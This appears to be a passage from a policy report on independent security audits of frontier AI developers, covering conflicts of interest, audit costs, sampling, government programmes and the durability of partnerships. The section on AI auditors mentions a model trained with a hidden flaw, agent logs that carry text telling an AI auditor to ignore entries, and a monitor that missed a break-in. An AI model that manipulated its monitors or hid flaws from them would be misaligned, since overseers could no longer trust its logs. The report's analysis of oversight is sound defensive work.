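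Giving all the work back to the FAA might not have been enough either. The House report describes FAA managers who sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers on other safety questions. A public salary removes one source of pressure, but a regulator can still become too attached to the company it oversees.

### Who pays the AI evaluators

Boeing's engineers worked for the company they checked. None of AI's best-known outside evaluators is in quite that position. The table shows four organisations' finances and their other ties to developers.

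| Organisation | Main sources of money | Other ties to developers |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, including about $17 million through the Audacious Project; no fees from developers for evaluations | Needs their models and permission to enter; its founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI |
| Irregular | Fees from developers and governments; investors, who put in $80 million in 2025 | Needs repeat business |
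| Apollo Research | Grants, and commercial work for developers | Needs access, and must protect OpenAI's confidential information |
| AVERI | Donors, including some staff of AI companies and a firm that insures AI | Does not plan to conduct audits itself; Miles Brundage, its founder, worked at OpenAI |

METR has the least financial conflict of interest of the three organisations that test models, but a developer that dislikes its conclusions can stop inviting it. It is somewhat reassuring that Anthropic gave METR employee-level access after METR had criticised the company's risk report in May, but one case can't show how a developer would react to a finding that threatened a product launch.

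AVERI's donors create a different conflict of interest. An insurer that covers AI companies would benefit if more of them were audited, so it has a reason to fund an institute that promotes auditing. This conflict is much weaker than taking fees from a company under audit, because no particular developer gains from a lenient standard. Still, AVERI might be slower than others to conclude that audits aren't worth their cost.

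Irregular's position affects research on AI security as well as testing. Gekker and colleagues disclose that its staff helped design the interviews and workshop behind their agenda, and that two of the authors founded the company and own shares in it. Irregular sells expert attack exercises, and specifications for them came second on the agenda's list for cost-effectiveness. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing agents, and a framework for managing the risks of agents came fourth on the same list.

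RAND, whose staff wrote much of the agenda, asked reviewers with no financial interest in the outcome to look for bias. After they read the full disclosure, RAND asked them whether the method favoured the authors' companies and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. The results don't look promotional, since a free library of security tools ranked first for cost-effectiveness. But disclosure and review can't show what a workshop designed by someone else would have ranked highest.

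An evaluator also needs to be able to report problems outside the company, which even one with no financial conflict may be unable to do. In Gujarat, every audit report went to the pollution board as well as the plant. By contrast, OpenAI's agreements with Goodfire and Apollo limit what those two organizations can tell the public.

People also move between developers and the bodies that check them. Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving both worked at OpenAI before taking senior posts at Britain's AI Security Institute. Former employees know where a company's weaknesses are likely to be, and leaving a well-paid job for a public institute does not suggest excessive loyalty to the company. Moves in the other direction are more worrying, because an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to embarrass it, whoever pays her now. Shares in a developer are a simpler problem, since an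 evaluator can sell them before she starts.

### Do checkers have to come from the labs?

Some people reply that these conflicts are unavoidable, because only people close to the frontier developers understand the systems well enough to check them. The 737 MAX case partly supports this view. FAA staff were more independent than Boeing's engineers, but they were too few and knew too little about MCAS to catch the problem.

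The reply is strongest for tests of whether a model would secretly work against its developer, a subject that perhaps a few hundred people know well. It is much weaker for checking that no single employee can copy the weights, because that takes ordinary security skills, which many people at banks and cloud companies have.

The scarcity of specialists is a good reason to use experts who know the labs, but it doesn't justify letting each lab pick its own, because someone other than the developer can choose and pay them. Gujarat got more honest reports from the same audit firms by changing who hired them and who checked their work.

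Government and industry can also divide the work so that the government uses private expertise but keeps the final judgement. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built for the government's testing centre. The government chose the subject, and Scale says the government should analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

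Some conflicts of interest remain. Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025, and Scale has written questions that the government may use to judge Meta's models. Scale says it keeps the questions secret so that no model can learn them in training. It now has to keep them from Meta, its largest shareholder, as well.

### What the remedies would cost

In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited company hired its auditor directly. In 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, Congress had put the auditors of public companies under a new oversight body that decides who may audit, investigates auditors and sets fines. Congress also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients, but it didn't make companies change auditors regularly, which three former heads of the American securities regulator had urged. Gujarat's auditors misreported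 despite the three-year limit, which suggests that regular changes wouldn't have been enough, because a new auditor still wants the next contract.

A common pool for AI would be cheap. The moderate-depth audit that Brundage and colleagues describe costs at least $1 million, so auditing six developers would cost about $6 million a year. Rechecking a fifth of the work might bring the total to $7.2 million, or $1.2 million per developer. In Gujarat, the whole reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300.

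Rechecks would work better if they repeated a fifth of the tests in every audit, instead of giving each audit a one-in-five chance of being repeated in full. Repeating whole audits at that rate would mean about one repeat a year among six developers, so an auditor with one client might wait five years for a recheck. If an auditor ran 100 tests and invented the results of ten, a second team that repeated 20 at random would have about a 90 per cent chance of checking at least one of the invented results. Rechecks would also expose honest auditors who lack skill, which random assignment alone can't do.

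A second team can measure pollution again to check whether a reading was right. Roughly the same is true of a sampled log entry or an attempt to copy a dummy file. A judgement that a company's security culture is sound can't be checked this way, so paying auditors for accuracy would work for only part of an AI audit.

| Remedy | Rough cost | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of interests | Almost nothing | Readers learn of a bias but can't correct for it |
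| Limits on shares, side business and job moves | Lost income for auditors, fewer recruits | Specialists are scarce and developers pay well |
| Common pool and assigned auditors | About $1 million per developer a year | Developers want to choose who sees their secrets; someone neutral has to run the pool |
| Rechecks by a second team | About a fifth more | More outsiders need access; existing auditors may resist |
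| Legal liability for bad audits | Insurance and legal fees | Losses can dwarf the fee, so auditors may refuse the work |
| Government assessors | Public salaries and secure facilities | Hiring is slow, and agencies can also grow close to companies |

Liability would make auditors pay for their own mistakes, but it may need a cap. Suppose an auditor charges $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of having to cover a loss the size of Target's. Her expected bill is $2.5 million, so she would turn the job down or charge several times as much. A $20 million cap would cut the expected bill to $200,000 and still hurt a careless auditor.

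Developers have a stronger objection to assigned auditors than textile plants did, because the plants' methods were hardly secret. One compromise would be to draw each auditor at random from a vetted list, excluding firms that have ties to the developer or currently work for its closest rivals. The developer could object to one name if it gave reasons. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's systems. Longer assignments would also limit how many outsiders learn a developer's secrets.

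The planned standards body, SAFA, could collect the fees and make the draw, but its founders are three of the developers that would be audited, and they would have to give up control of the list and the budget. The Accord leaves each signatory to hire its own auditor by 31 December, so the first audits under it will use the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The signatories could still arrange for a second team, chosen by none of them, to repeat part of the work.

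In December 2020, after the 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed a law that still lets aircraft makers' employees act for the FAA but requires the FAA to approve each of them and penalizes managers who interfere with their work. The FAA must also examine new safety-critical features itself before it delegates work on them. AI developers could agree to similar terms for embedded evaluators. But without a regulator to impose the penalties, an evaluator under pressure could do little except say so publicly, if her contract allowed it.

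## Can checking keep pace with AI?

Six frontier developers are few enough to audit every year at modest cost, but far more organisations build products on their models or deploy AI agents. Suppose there are 5,000 of these deployers and a thorough security audit takes 400 hours. Auditing them all once a year would take two million hours, the work of nearly 1,200 full-time auditors.

Each organisation also has more to check. A company with 200 employees might run 2,000 agents, each with its own permissions and activity log. But many agents are copies, which reduces the work. If 1,000 of them run the same model with the same permissions, an auditor can test one thoroughly and confirm that the other 999 match it.

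Systems also change between checks. If a fault appears at a random time and an auditor comes once a year, the fault will last six months on average before the auditor can find it. With weekly checks, it would last three or four days. INPO can visit a reactor every two years because the machinery changes slowly, but an AI developer may change who has access to its model weights several times a month.

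### What a random sample can find

An auditor doesn't have to read every record. If a share q of the records break a rule and she picks n of them at random, the chance that she finds at least one violation is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Each record she picks has a 1 − q chance of being clean, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 − q)ⁿ. The table gives the sample size she needs for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation.

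| Share of records that break the rule | Random records needed |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |

A sample of 59 records works about as well for a log of ten million as for one of ten thousand, so when violations are common, longer logs need little extra checking.

Sampling fails when a single bad record matters. The auditor in the earlier example sampled 300 of 40,000 reads of the weights. If one of those reads was a theft, she had a 0.75 per cent chance of picking it. For a 95 per cent chance, she would have to examine 38,000. Longer logs do make her job harder here, because in a log of ten million reads, a sample of 300 would have a 0.003 per cent chance of including the theft.

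The formula is also useless if the developer chooses the sample. If 5 per cent of the 40,000 reads broke the rule, the developer could still pick all 59 from the 38,000 clean ones. One remedy is for the developer to publish a hash of the complete log before the auditor draws her random numbers, so that it can't swap records afterwards.

### FedRAMP's queue

FedRAMP, a US government programme, reviews cloud services before federal agencies rely on them. Under its original process, a provider assembled a package that could run to thousands of pages, hired an outside assessor and found an agency to sponsor it, according to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026). FedRAMP staff then did a final review. In a July post, FedRAMP (2025) said it had approved fewer than 350 services in ten years. By late 2024, nearly 90 services were waiting, and approval took more than a year and sometimes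 almost two, according to a September post by FedRAMP (2025).

Significant changes to approved services also needed approval, and a software industry group complained in 2023 that this took 4 to 12 months. On that schedule, an AI developer might replace a model before anyone had approved it.

ProPublica investigated FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a set of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data. In 2020 reviewers asked for diagrams that showed where the system encrypts data as it moves between servers. By October 2023 they had spent 480 hours on the review and still lacked the diagrams they wanted. Microsoft says that it provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. Agencies could use the product during the review, and it spread through the government. The reviewers had reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall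 security posture", but FedRAMP approved the product in December 2024, largely because so many agencies already depended on it.

AI auditors could easily end up in the same position. A hospital network that has used a model for three years can't readily stop using it when an auditor finally reports that she couldn't verify its security.

FedRAMP cleared its backlog in 2025, mostly by moving staff to assessments. At the end of 2024, fewer than 20 of its more than 80 staff did this work, according to Federal News Network's *FedRAMP putting final pieces in place for major modernization effort* (2026). Once nearly all of them did, the average review time fell from a year to under 30 days. A FedRAMP timeline lists a record 144 approvals in the 2025 fiscal year.

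The reviewers also had an easier job, because FedRAMP's board let them concentrate on whether agencies had enough information to judge the risk, instead of trying to remove all risk. The agency that houses FedRAMP told ProPublica that the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". Many agencies lack the staff to judge that themselves, so some of the work may have left the queue because nobody does it any more. FedRAMP is down to about two dozen employees and $10 million a year, and former staff told ProPublica that it has become little more than a rubber stamp.

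### Too few assessors for the Pentagon

CMMC, the Pentagon's scheme for certifying contractors, relies on private assessors. Smith (2026), in *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*, reports that 92 assessment companies were authorised in December 2025, while about 80,000 contractors needed Level 2 certification. If all those contractors needed an outside assessment every three years, each company would have to complete about 290 a year, more than one every working day.

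The number of assessment companies had reached 103 by May, according to *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026). One consultant quoted there estimated that roughly 1 per cent of the contractors that needed a Level 2 certificate had one. *More CMMC Concerns Highlighted In The New GAO Report* (Gotthelf, 2026) explains that Congress's auditors had already found that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors.

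On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon paused the next phase of CMMC, which would have made outside assessments mandatory for many contractors from 10 November. Officials wanted to reduce the cost and complexity for small contractors, according to Alspach's *CMMC* (2026). Self-assessments remain in force, so many contractors are again assessing their own security, a practice CMMC was supposed to end. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey in which 78 per cent of contractors had a certificate or were still working towards one. The survey came from Redspin, whose vice president is a certified assessor. In October a Pentagon task force outlined steps to fix the programme's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

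Authorising assessors faster might speed up checking but weaken the vetting of the assessors themselves. Reuters reported that the Pentagon's inspector general examined 11 assessors and found that two had received authorisation without signing the required background agreements and codes of conduct.

### More flaws than anyone can sort

NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, where analysts add details such as severity scores and affected products to the flaws in the CVE catalogue. Security teams use these details to decide what to fix first. CVE submissions rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. NIST's analysts processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but they couldn't clear a backlog that had started in early 2024. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST's Harold Booth told a conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST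 Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*.

Since 15 April 2026, NIST has promptly analysed only the software flaws it considers most important, including those that attackers already exploit. It moved the backlog of flaws published before March into a "Not Scheduled" category. It also stopped routinely giving its own severity score when the submitter has already supplied one. The submitter may be the company that made the faulty software, in which case customers lose an independent opinion of how serious the flaw is.

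Volunteers who maintain open-source software have had a similar problem with reports written by AI. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In 2025 he complained of confident, detailed reports about flaws that didn't exist. Fewer than one in twenty of the reports curl received that year identified a real vulnerability. If three volunteers each spend an hour on every report, together they spend more than 60 hours for each real flaw they find, while the sender may have spent a few minutes.

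Curl began asking reporters whether they had used AI, and banned people who sent invented flaws. At the end of January 2026 it stopped paying for reports, to remove the incentive to send guesses. Node.js, another widely used project, began accepting reports only from people with a record of valid ones. That rule keeps out most bogus reports, but also newcomers who have found a real flaw.

AI produces good reports as well as bad ones. In the autumn of 2025, a researcher using AI tools sent curl a long list of problems that led to dozens of fixes. By the following spring, Stenberg was describing a large number of mostly good reports, which still took up hours of his day. Better AI therefore doesn't relieve the maintainers, because somebody has to confirm and fix each real flaw. The government's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, is meant to help sort the reports.

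### Spending less human time on each check

One way to keep up is to match the effort to the risk. Mitch and colleagues call this proportionality and treat it as a guiding principle of the regimes they studied. FedRAMP now has four classes, A to D, with more demanding requirements at each step. In the earlier example, an authority could give 50 high-risk deployers the full 400-hour audit and spend two hours on each of the other 4,950. That would take about 30,000 hours instead of two million.

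The danger is wrongly putting a company in the lower group. The intruders who breached Target got in through a refrigeration contractor, which few people would have considered high-risk. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss flaws with a serious impact, and lets users email it to request an analysis.

FedRAMP's redesign, called 20x, tries to replace written descriptions with evidence that computers collect continuously. Under the old rules, a provider might write a paragraph saying that all administrators log in with a second factor. Under 20x, a program could check every administrator's account each day and report how many comply. Providers at Class C, roughly the old "moderate" level, must have at least two automated methods for each security indicator and supply six months of results, according to Bright Defense's *FedRAMP 20x Reshapes Federal Cloud Certification*. They must also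 update their certification packages as changes occur, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services*. For many changes, FedRAMP is replacing advance approval with a notice to customers, which removes the wait but also the chance to object before the change is made.

Staff time is still scarce. In the first pilot, FedRAMP received 26 complete submissions and reviewed only 13, partly because of a government shutdown, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*. The first three companies in the second pilot each got five or six hours with FedRAMP's leaders before they submitted anything. As of May 2026, most federal agencies had not reviewed a 20x package.

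FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) opened the new route to all providers in June. The AI company Perplexity was the first to earn a full Class C certificate (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). By 3 November, nearly 100 other products, including one from Anthropic, had begun the process. These cases are too few and too recent to show whether the automated evidence catches more faults than the old packages did.

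Automated evidence also covers only what somebody thought to measure. Mondaq's *Time For A Change* notes that providers largely define and justify their own security methods. The developer in the earlier example would have passed a daily check of employees' accounts, even though its backup program could read the weights without using an employee's account.

Sharing tests among many organisations also saves time. Each quarter, FedRAMP tests the security inboxes that its certified providers must keep, and one message can go to hundreds of companies. A government institute could test a model once on behalf of every deployer that uses it, much as one public certificate log serves every browser. Each deployer would then have to check only its own setup, such as which files its agents can open. But a mistake in a shared test reaches every organisation that relies on it. Other agencies took the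 Justice Department's approval of GCC High as a sign that the product met federal standards.

### AI auditors and their errors

Gekker and colleagues suggest using AI itself to audit systems at scale. AI has already done well at finding flaws in code. In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest in which seven automated systems searched large open-source programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws, or 86 per cent, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

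False alarms were a bigger problem in a test that the security company Semgrep published the next month. Semgrep had two coding agents look for flaws in 11 open-source web applications. Only 14 per cent of the flaws that Anthropic's Claude Code reported were real, and only 18 per cent of those that OpenAI's Codex reported were. Repeating the same search on the same code could also give different results. Semgrep sells a rival kind of scanner, so it had some interest in the outcome.

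Auditing a model is harder than auditing code. In July 2025 Anthropic gave an AI investigator a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden flaw. The investigator identified the flaw in 13 per cent of its attempts, and in 42 per cent when Anthropic combined the findings of many parallel investigations.

Results from 2026 are better but still mixed. In February OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm published a test based on 120 flaws that human auditors had found in blockchain programs, and the best AI agent detected fewer than half. In April Anthropic had professionals review 198 flaw reports written by its Mythos Preview model, and they gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of cases. The company was testing its own product, and the test couldn't measure how many flaws the model missed. Models have improved since, so today's error rates are probably lower.

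When violations are rare, even a low error rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose an AI auditor reads a million agent actions, of which ten broke the rules. If it catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless actions, it will raise 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. People would need more than 800 hours to review them at five minutes each. If the auditor wrongly flagged only one harmless action in 10,000, there would be about 100 false alarms, and one person could review all the alarms in about nine hours.

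People can estimate how many violations an AI auditor misses by reviewing a random sample of the records it cleared. If they review 299 and find no violations, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 of the cleared records contain one. Among 100,000 cleared records, that could still mean almost 1,000 missed violations. Planting test violations works better for detecting misses that are rare and serious. A tester could have an agent copy a dummy file and see whether the AI auditor notices, although an auditor that spots obvious plants may still overlook a careful thief.

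An AI auditor may share the blind spots of the system it watches, especially if the same company built both, as with the Anthropic monitor that missed the Mythos 5 break-in. An agent's log may also contain text that manipulates the auditor, such as an instruction to ignore the next entry. A second auditor built on another company's model would help, though models trained on similar data can make similar mistakes.

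### Thousands of deployers, a handful of developers

The table sorts the checks by what makes the human work grow.

| Check | What adds human work | Where it is practical |
|---|---|---|
| Automated checks of settings and accounts | Alarms that someone must investigate | Thousands of deployers |
| Shared test of a model | New versions of the model | Every deployer that uses the model |
| AI review of code and logs | Alarms, and samples to recheck | Thousands of deployers for common faults; developers too, with human review |
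| Random samples of records | The number of organisations, but hardly the length of their logs | High-risk deployers and frontier developers |
| Staff interviews and attempts to steal a dummy file | Every organisation, and every major change | Frontier developers and a few high-risk deployers |
| Embedded evaluators | Every organisation, permanently | Frontier developers |

Most deployers never hold a frontier model's weights, so they can do without the most expensive checks. They mainly need to limit what their agents can reach, keep good logs and install security updates quickly, and software can check much of this. An exception is a deployer, even a small one, that runs a developer's model in its own data centre, because a thief could steal the weights from it as easily as from the developer.

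Even a 4,000-hour audit of each of six frontier developers every year would take only 24,000 hours, or about 14 full-time auditors. The number of developers is therefore no reason to settle for automated evidence at these companies, where a single theft matters most. It is harder to check the volume of activity inside each company. METR's six evaluators at Anthropic can interview staff and test a backup program, but to follow what thousands of agents do overnight, they will need AI auditors that Anthropic didn't build.

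## Do partnerships outlast their funding and political support?

Gekker and colleagues estimate that a partnership aiming for SL5 would have to last until at least 2031. By then Americans will have elected a president and three Congresses, and Congress will have had to agree on five annual budgets. Several American security partnerships have recently ended after much less political and budgetary change.

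### The end of federal chemical inspections

From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security ran the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists. Murray (2023) writes in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that the programme had screened more than 40,000 plants and classed 3,200 as high-risk. CISA inspectors made about 160 visits a month and, on more than a third of them, found a security gap that the plant then had to fix.

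Compliance with the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) was mandatory, but Congress had given the law an expiry date. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years. The Senate didn't take up the bill, and the programme ended on 28 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Senator Rand Paul had argued that CFATS burdened businesses and duplicated other agencies' work. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had given this argument some support by finding partly duplicate requirements in six of eight federal programmes.

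Plants could still ask CISA for help through ChemLock, a voluntary scheme that offered assessments, exercises and training. Murray, who led CISA's chemical security work, called it "in no way a replacement for CFATS", though she was asking Congress to restore her own programme. Based on her inspection figures, inspectors working at the old rate would have made about 6,400 more visits by the end of November 2026 and found gaps on more than 2,100 of them.

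ChemLock then lost support too. The administration proposed eliminating it in its 2026 budget, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026). GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026) reports that CISA's staff for the chemical sector fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. CISA still offers training and guidance but has reduced or ended most assessments at plants.

Without the government, a plant can keep its fences and guards but can't check its staff against the federal terrorist watchlist. CISA had been checking about 9,000 names a month. Over the programme's lifetime, these checks found only just over ten people with possible terrorist ties, so it is hard to say how much harm losing the checks has done. GAO recommended a voluntary way to continue them, but the department disagreed. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the government vet AI developers' researchers, which would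 make developers depend on the government in the same way.

### The review board and the advisory council

The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022, brought officials and company experts together to investigate major computer break-ins. In 2024 it publicly blamed a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service on a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft.

On 20 January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB). The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* quotes a memo that gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources". At the time, the board was investigating how the Chinese group Salt Typhoon had broken into telecommunications companies, nine of them by Cybersecurity Dive's count.

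A dismissed member told Axios that the board had needed a few years to work out how to run its investigations. According to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), a former member expected any successors to start the Salt Typhoon inquiry over, although they would have notes from the interviews.

In March 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Since 2006, CIPAC had exempted meetings between agencies and industry groups from the law that opens federal advisory committees to the public. Companies could still talk to the government afterwards, but they had lost a legal basis for giving it joint advice in private.

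An AI partnership, the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, ended in the same month. It was set up in 2024, and its members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025) lists it among the committees that the department decided to close. A later administration could close all three of these bodies without Congress because they had been created without a new act of Congress.

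### The states' ISAC and the CVE contract

The Multi-State ISAC warns state and local governments about cyberattacks. It belongs to a nonprofit, the Center for Internet Security, but relied heavily on federal money. Security Careers Help's *A Double Blow to America's Cyber Defense* reports that CISA cut $10 million, about half the budget, in March 2025. When the remaining federal agreement ended that September, the nonprofit kept the ISAC running by starting to charge members a fee, which may drive away small towns that have no security staff of their own.

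CVE, the catalogue that gives each software flaw a number, nearly lost its funding in 2025. On 15 April, MITRE warned that its government contract to run the catalogue would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract for eleven months just in time. Some members of CVE's board announced a separate foundation to end the catalogue's dependence on one government, and in May the European Union opened a vulnerability database that it had already been preparing.

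The CVE catalogue has outlasted that extension. Security teams around the world use CVE numbers every day, so they noticed the threat to its funding at once and protested. Hardly anyone outside a chemical plant notices a missed inspection. Checks on whether one employee can copy a developer's weights would be similarly hard for outsiders to notice, so a body that runs them might find fewer defenders if its money ran out.

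### A law on short extensions

The 2015 information-sharing Act, which protects companies that exchange threat information, also had an expiry date. Its protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Congress revived them each time in a funding bill. The current extension runs out on 11 December 2026, and in late November Congress still hadn't agreed on a longer one.

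Disputes that have little to do with cyber threats are holding up a long renewal of the Act. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it, wants any long renewal to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The House put an extension through 2035 into its annual defence bill. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debating its own version of that bill, but this was too few votes to proceed. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the Democratic leader objected to military action involving Iran and to the bill's overall cost.

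It is less clear how much harm the lapses did. About a month into the first lapse, a senior CISA official said sharing was "holding steady" (The Record, *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says*, 2025). *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, says sharing slowed but didn't collapse. The health sector's ISAC saw companies become less willing to tell the government about threats, and companies involved their lawyers more often before sharing anything.

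Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen much change. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share. Daniel's members were already sharing, while most frontier developers have little experience of it, so that discouragement would matter more for them.

Congress gave the Act an expiry date so that lawmakers would have to review its effect on civil liberties and update it as threats changed. CNAS argues that in ten years this arrangement has produced deadlines but no reliable reform. The House version adds a definition of AI, and Daniel wants the law to cover distillation attacks explicitly. He would renew the Act as it stands for a few years to give Congress time to make useful revisions like these.

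### CAISSI's names, directors and silence

The Commerce Department's testing centre has had three names in three years. It began as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Its mission also shifted from safety towards standards, national security and serving as industry's main contact in government. The testing partnerships survived the change of administration, though Edwards notes that the department renegotiated them to match its new directives.

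NIST's AI testing centre has struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he took charge. Some officials linked this to the administration's dispute with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reports that his successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting director of the centre since then.

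CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. Moderate-depth audits of six developers would use up most of that $10 million. The British institute has also been more stable, continuing under governments of both main parties since 2023 despite a change of name.

The Hindustan Times, citing unnamed people, reported that in June 2026 National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the American centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda and that the administration was "working closely together".

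On 8 November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had been asking why since August. Two former officials also said that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the centre.

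In June the centre was still evaluating models for use inside government, and its parent institute has launched other public work. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme that will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data. But customers have lost the centre's published judgements of particular models, which were the part of its work they could use.

### The Super Intelligence Force

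On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure and civil society groups. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is also involved.

CISA has long been the government's main security contact for infrastructure operators, but Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the agency was "nowhere to be seen" in the plan. CISA still works on AI security, including Gold Eagle, and helped write the October practices on control incidents. But if the task force leaves it out, a hospital or power company may have to deal with unfamiliar officials when an AI agent gets into its network.

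Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the appointments treat model safety as a national security matter for the executive to handle in secret. Clayton and Michael can probably get intelligence and defence agencies to cooperate, which a small centre in the Commerce Department could not do. The force has already had some effect, since the Accord's signatories accepted their target dates at the 3 December meeting.

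Those dates run only to the end of January 2027. In November the administration still hadn't said how it would monitor whether companies carried out the Accord. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who led Trump's AI policy when his term began, both left those jobs in 2026. A company that makes an agreement with the present force may therefore have to deal with different people, with different priorities, well before it could reach SL5.

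### How quickly a government can rebuild

Supporters of flexible arrangements can point to their speed. Between June and October 2026, the government produced Executive Order 14409 and its testing framework, Gold Eagle, the Accord, the Super Intelligence Force and the practices on control incidents. By comparison, binding standards for the electricity grid took almost four years after the 2003 blackout.

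A flexible body can take on a new problem, such as AI agents that break into other organisations, without waiting for Congress. If the body is poorly suited to the new problem, replacing it may be better than preserving it.

This argument is strong for arrangements that consist mostly of meetings, guidance and emergency contacts, but weaker for inspection. The Cyber Safety Review Board took years to settle how it worked, and a new memo would not replace the 162 people missing from CISA's chemical staff.

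An interruption also leaves a gap in the evidence. Suppose an auditor tests access to a developer's weights in 2026 but then loses her funding, and a new auditor starts in 2028. The new auditor can test the controls in place then, but she can't interview employees who have left or repeat an attempt to steal a dummy file from a system that no longer exists. If the developer has published a daily hash of its access log, she can at least check that nobody has altered the old entries. The developer would also have to agree to give her access, and may be less willing than it was in 2026.

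### What could make an AI arrangement last

If a checking body's only funder has a 20 per cent chance of withdrawing in any year, the body has about a 33 per cent chance of lasting five years (0.8⁵). With three such funders, any one of which could keep it going, the chance is about 70 per cent (1 − 0.67³), even if nobody replaces those that leave. This assumes that the funders decide independently, but three federal departments might withdraw together because they answer to the same president, and three AI developers might do so because the same fall in investment would hurt them all.

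Member dues protect a body from changes in government, as they have protected INPO since 1979, but they make it depend on the companies it checks. A statute helps only while it is in force, and both the 2015 Act and the legal authority for CFATS lapsed. Even a permanent law needs officials to carry it out. The 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents has no expiry date, but officials missed the October 2025 deadline for its rule.

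A partnership run by a nonprofit can keep its staff and records when a grant ends, as the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center did. If one government withdraws its support, similar bodies abroad can continue some of the work, although the same flaw may have different numbers in separate vulnerability catalogues.

The table shows which of these supports the current AI arrangements have.

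| Arrangement | Member dues | Several funders | Statute of its own | Nonprofit home | Similar body abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | No | No | No | No | Yes, in Britain |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | No | No | No | No | Yes, in the United States |
| Gold Eagle and the Super Intelligence Force | No | No | No | No | No close equivalent |
| The Accord | No | Each company pays for its own checks | No | No | No |
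| Frontier Model Forum | Yes | Yes, but all in one industry | No | Yes | No |
| METR | No | Yes, donors | No | Yes | Partly, since the UK institute does similar tests |
| EU AI Office | No | No | Yes | No | No close equivalent |

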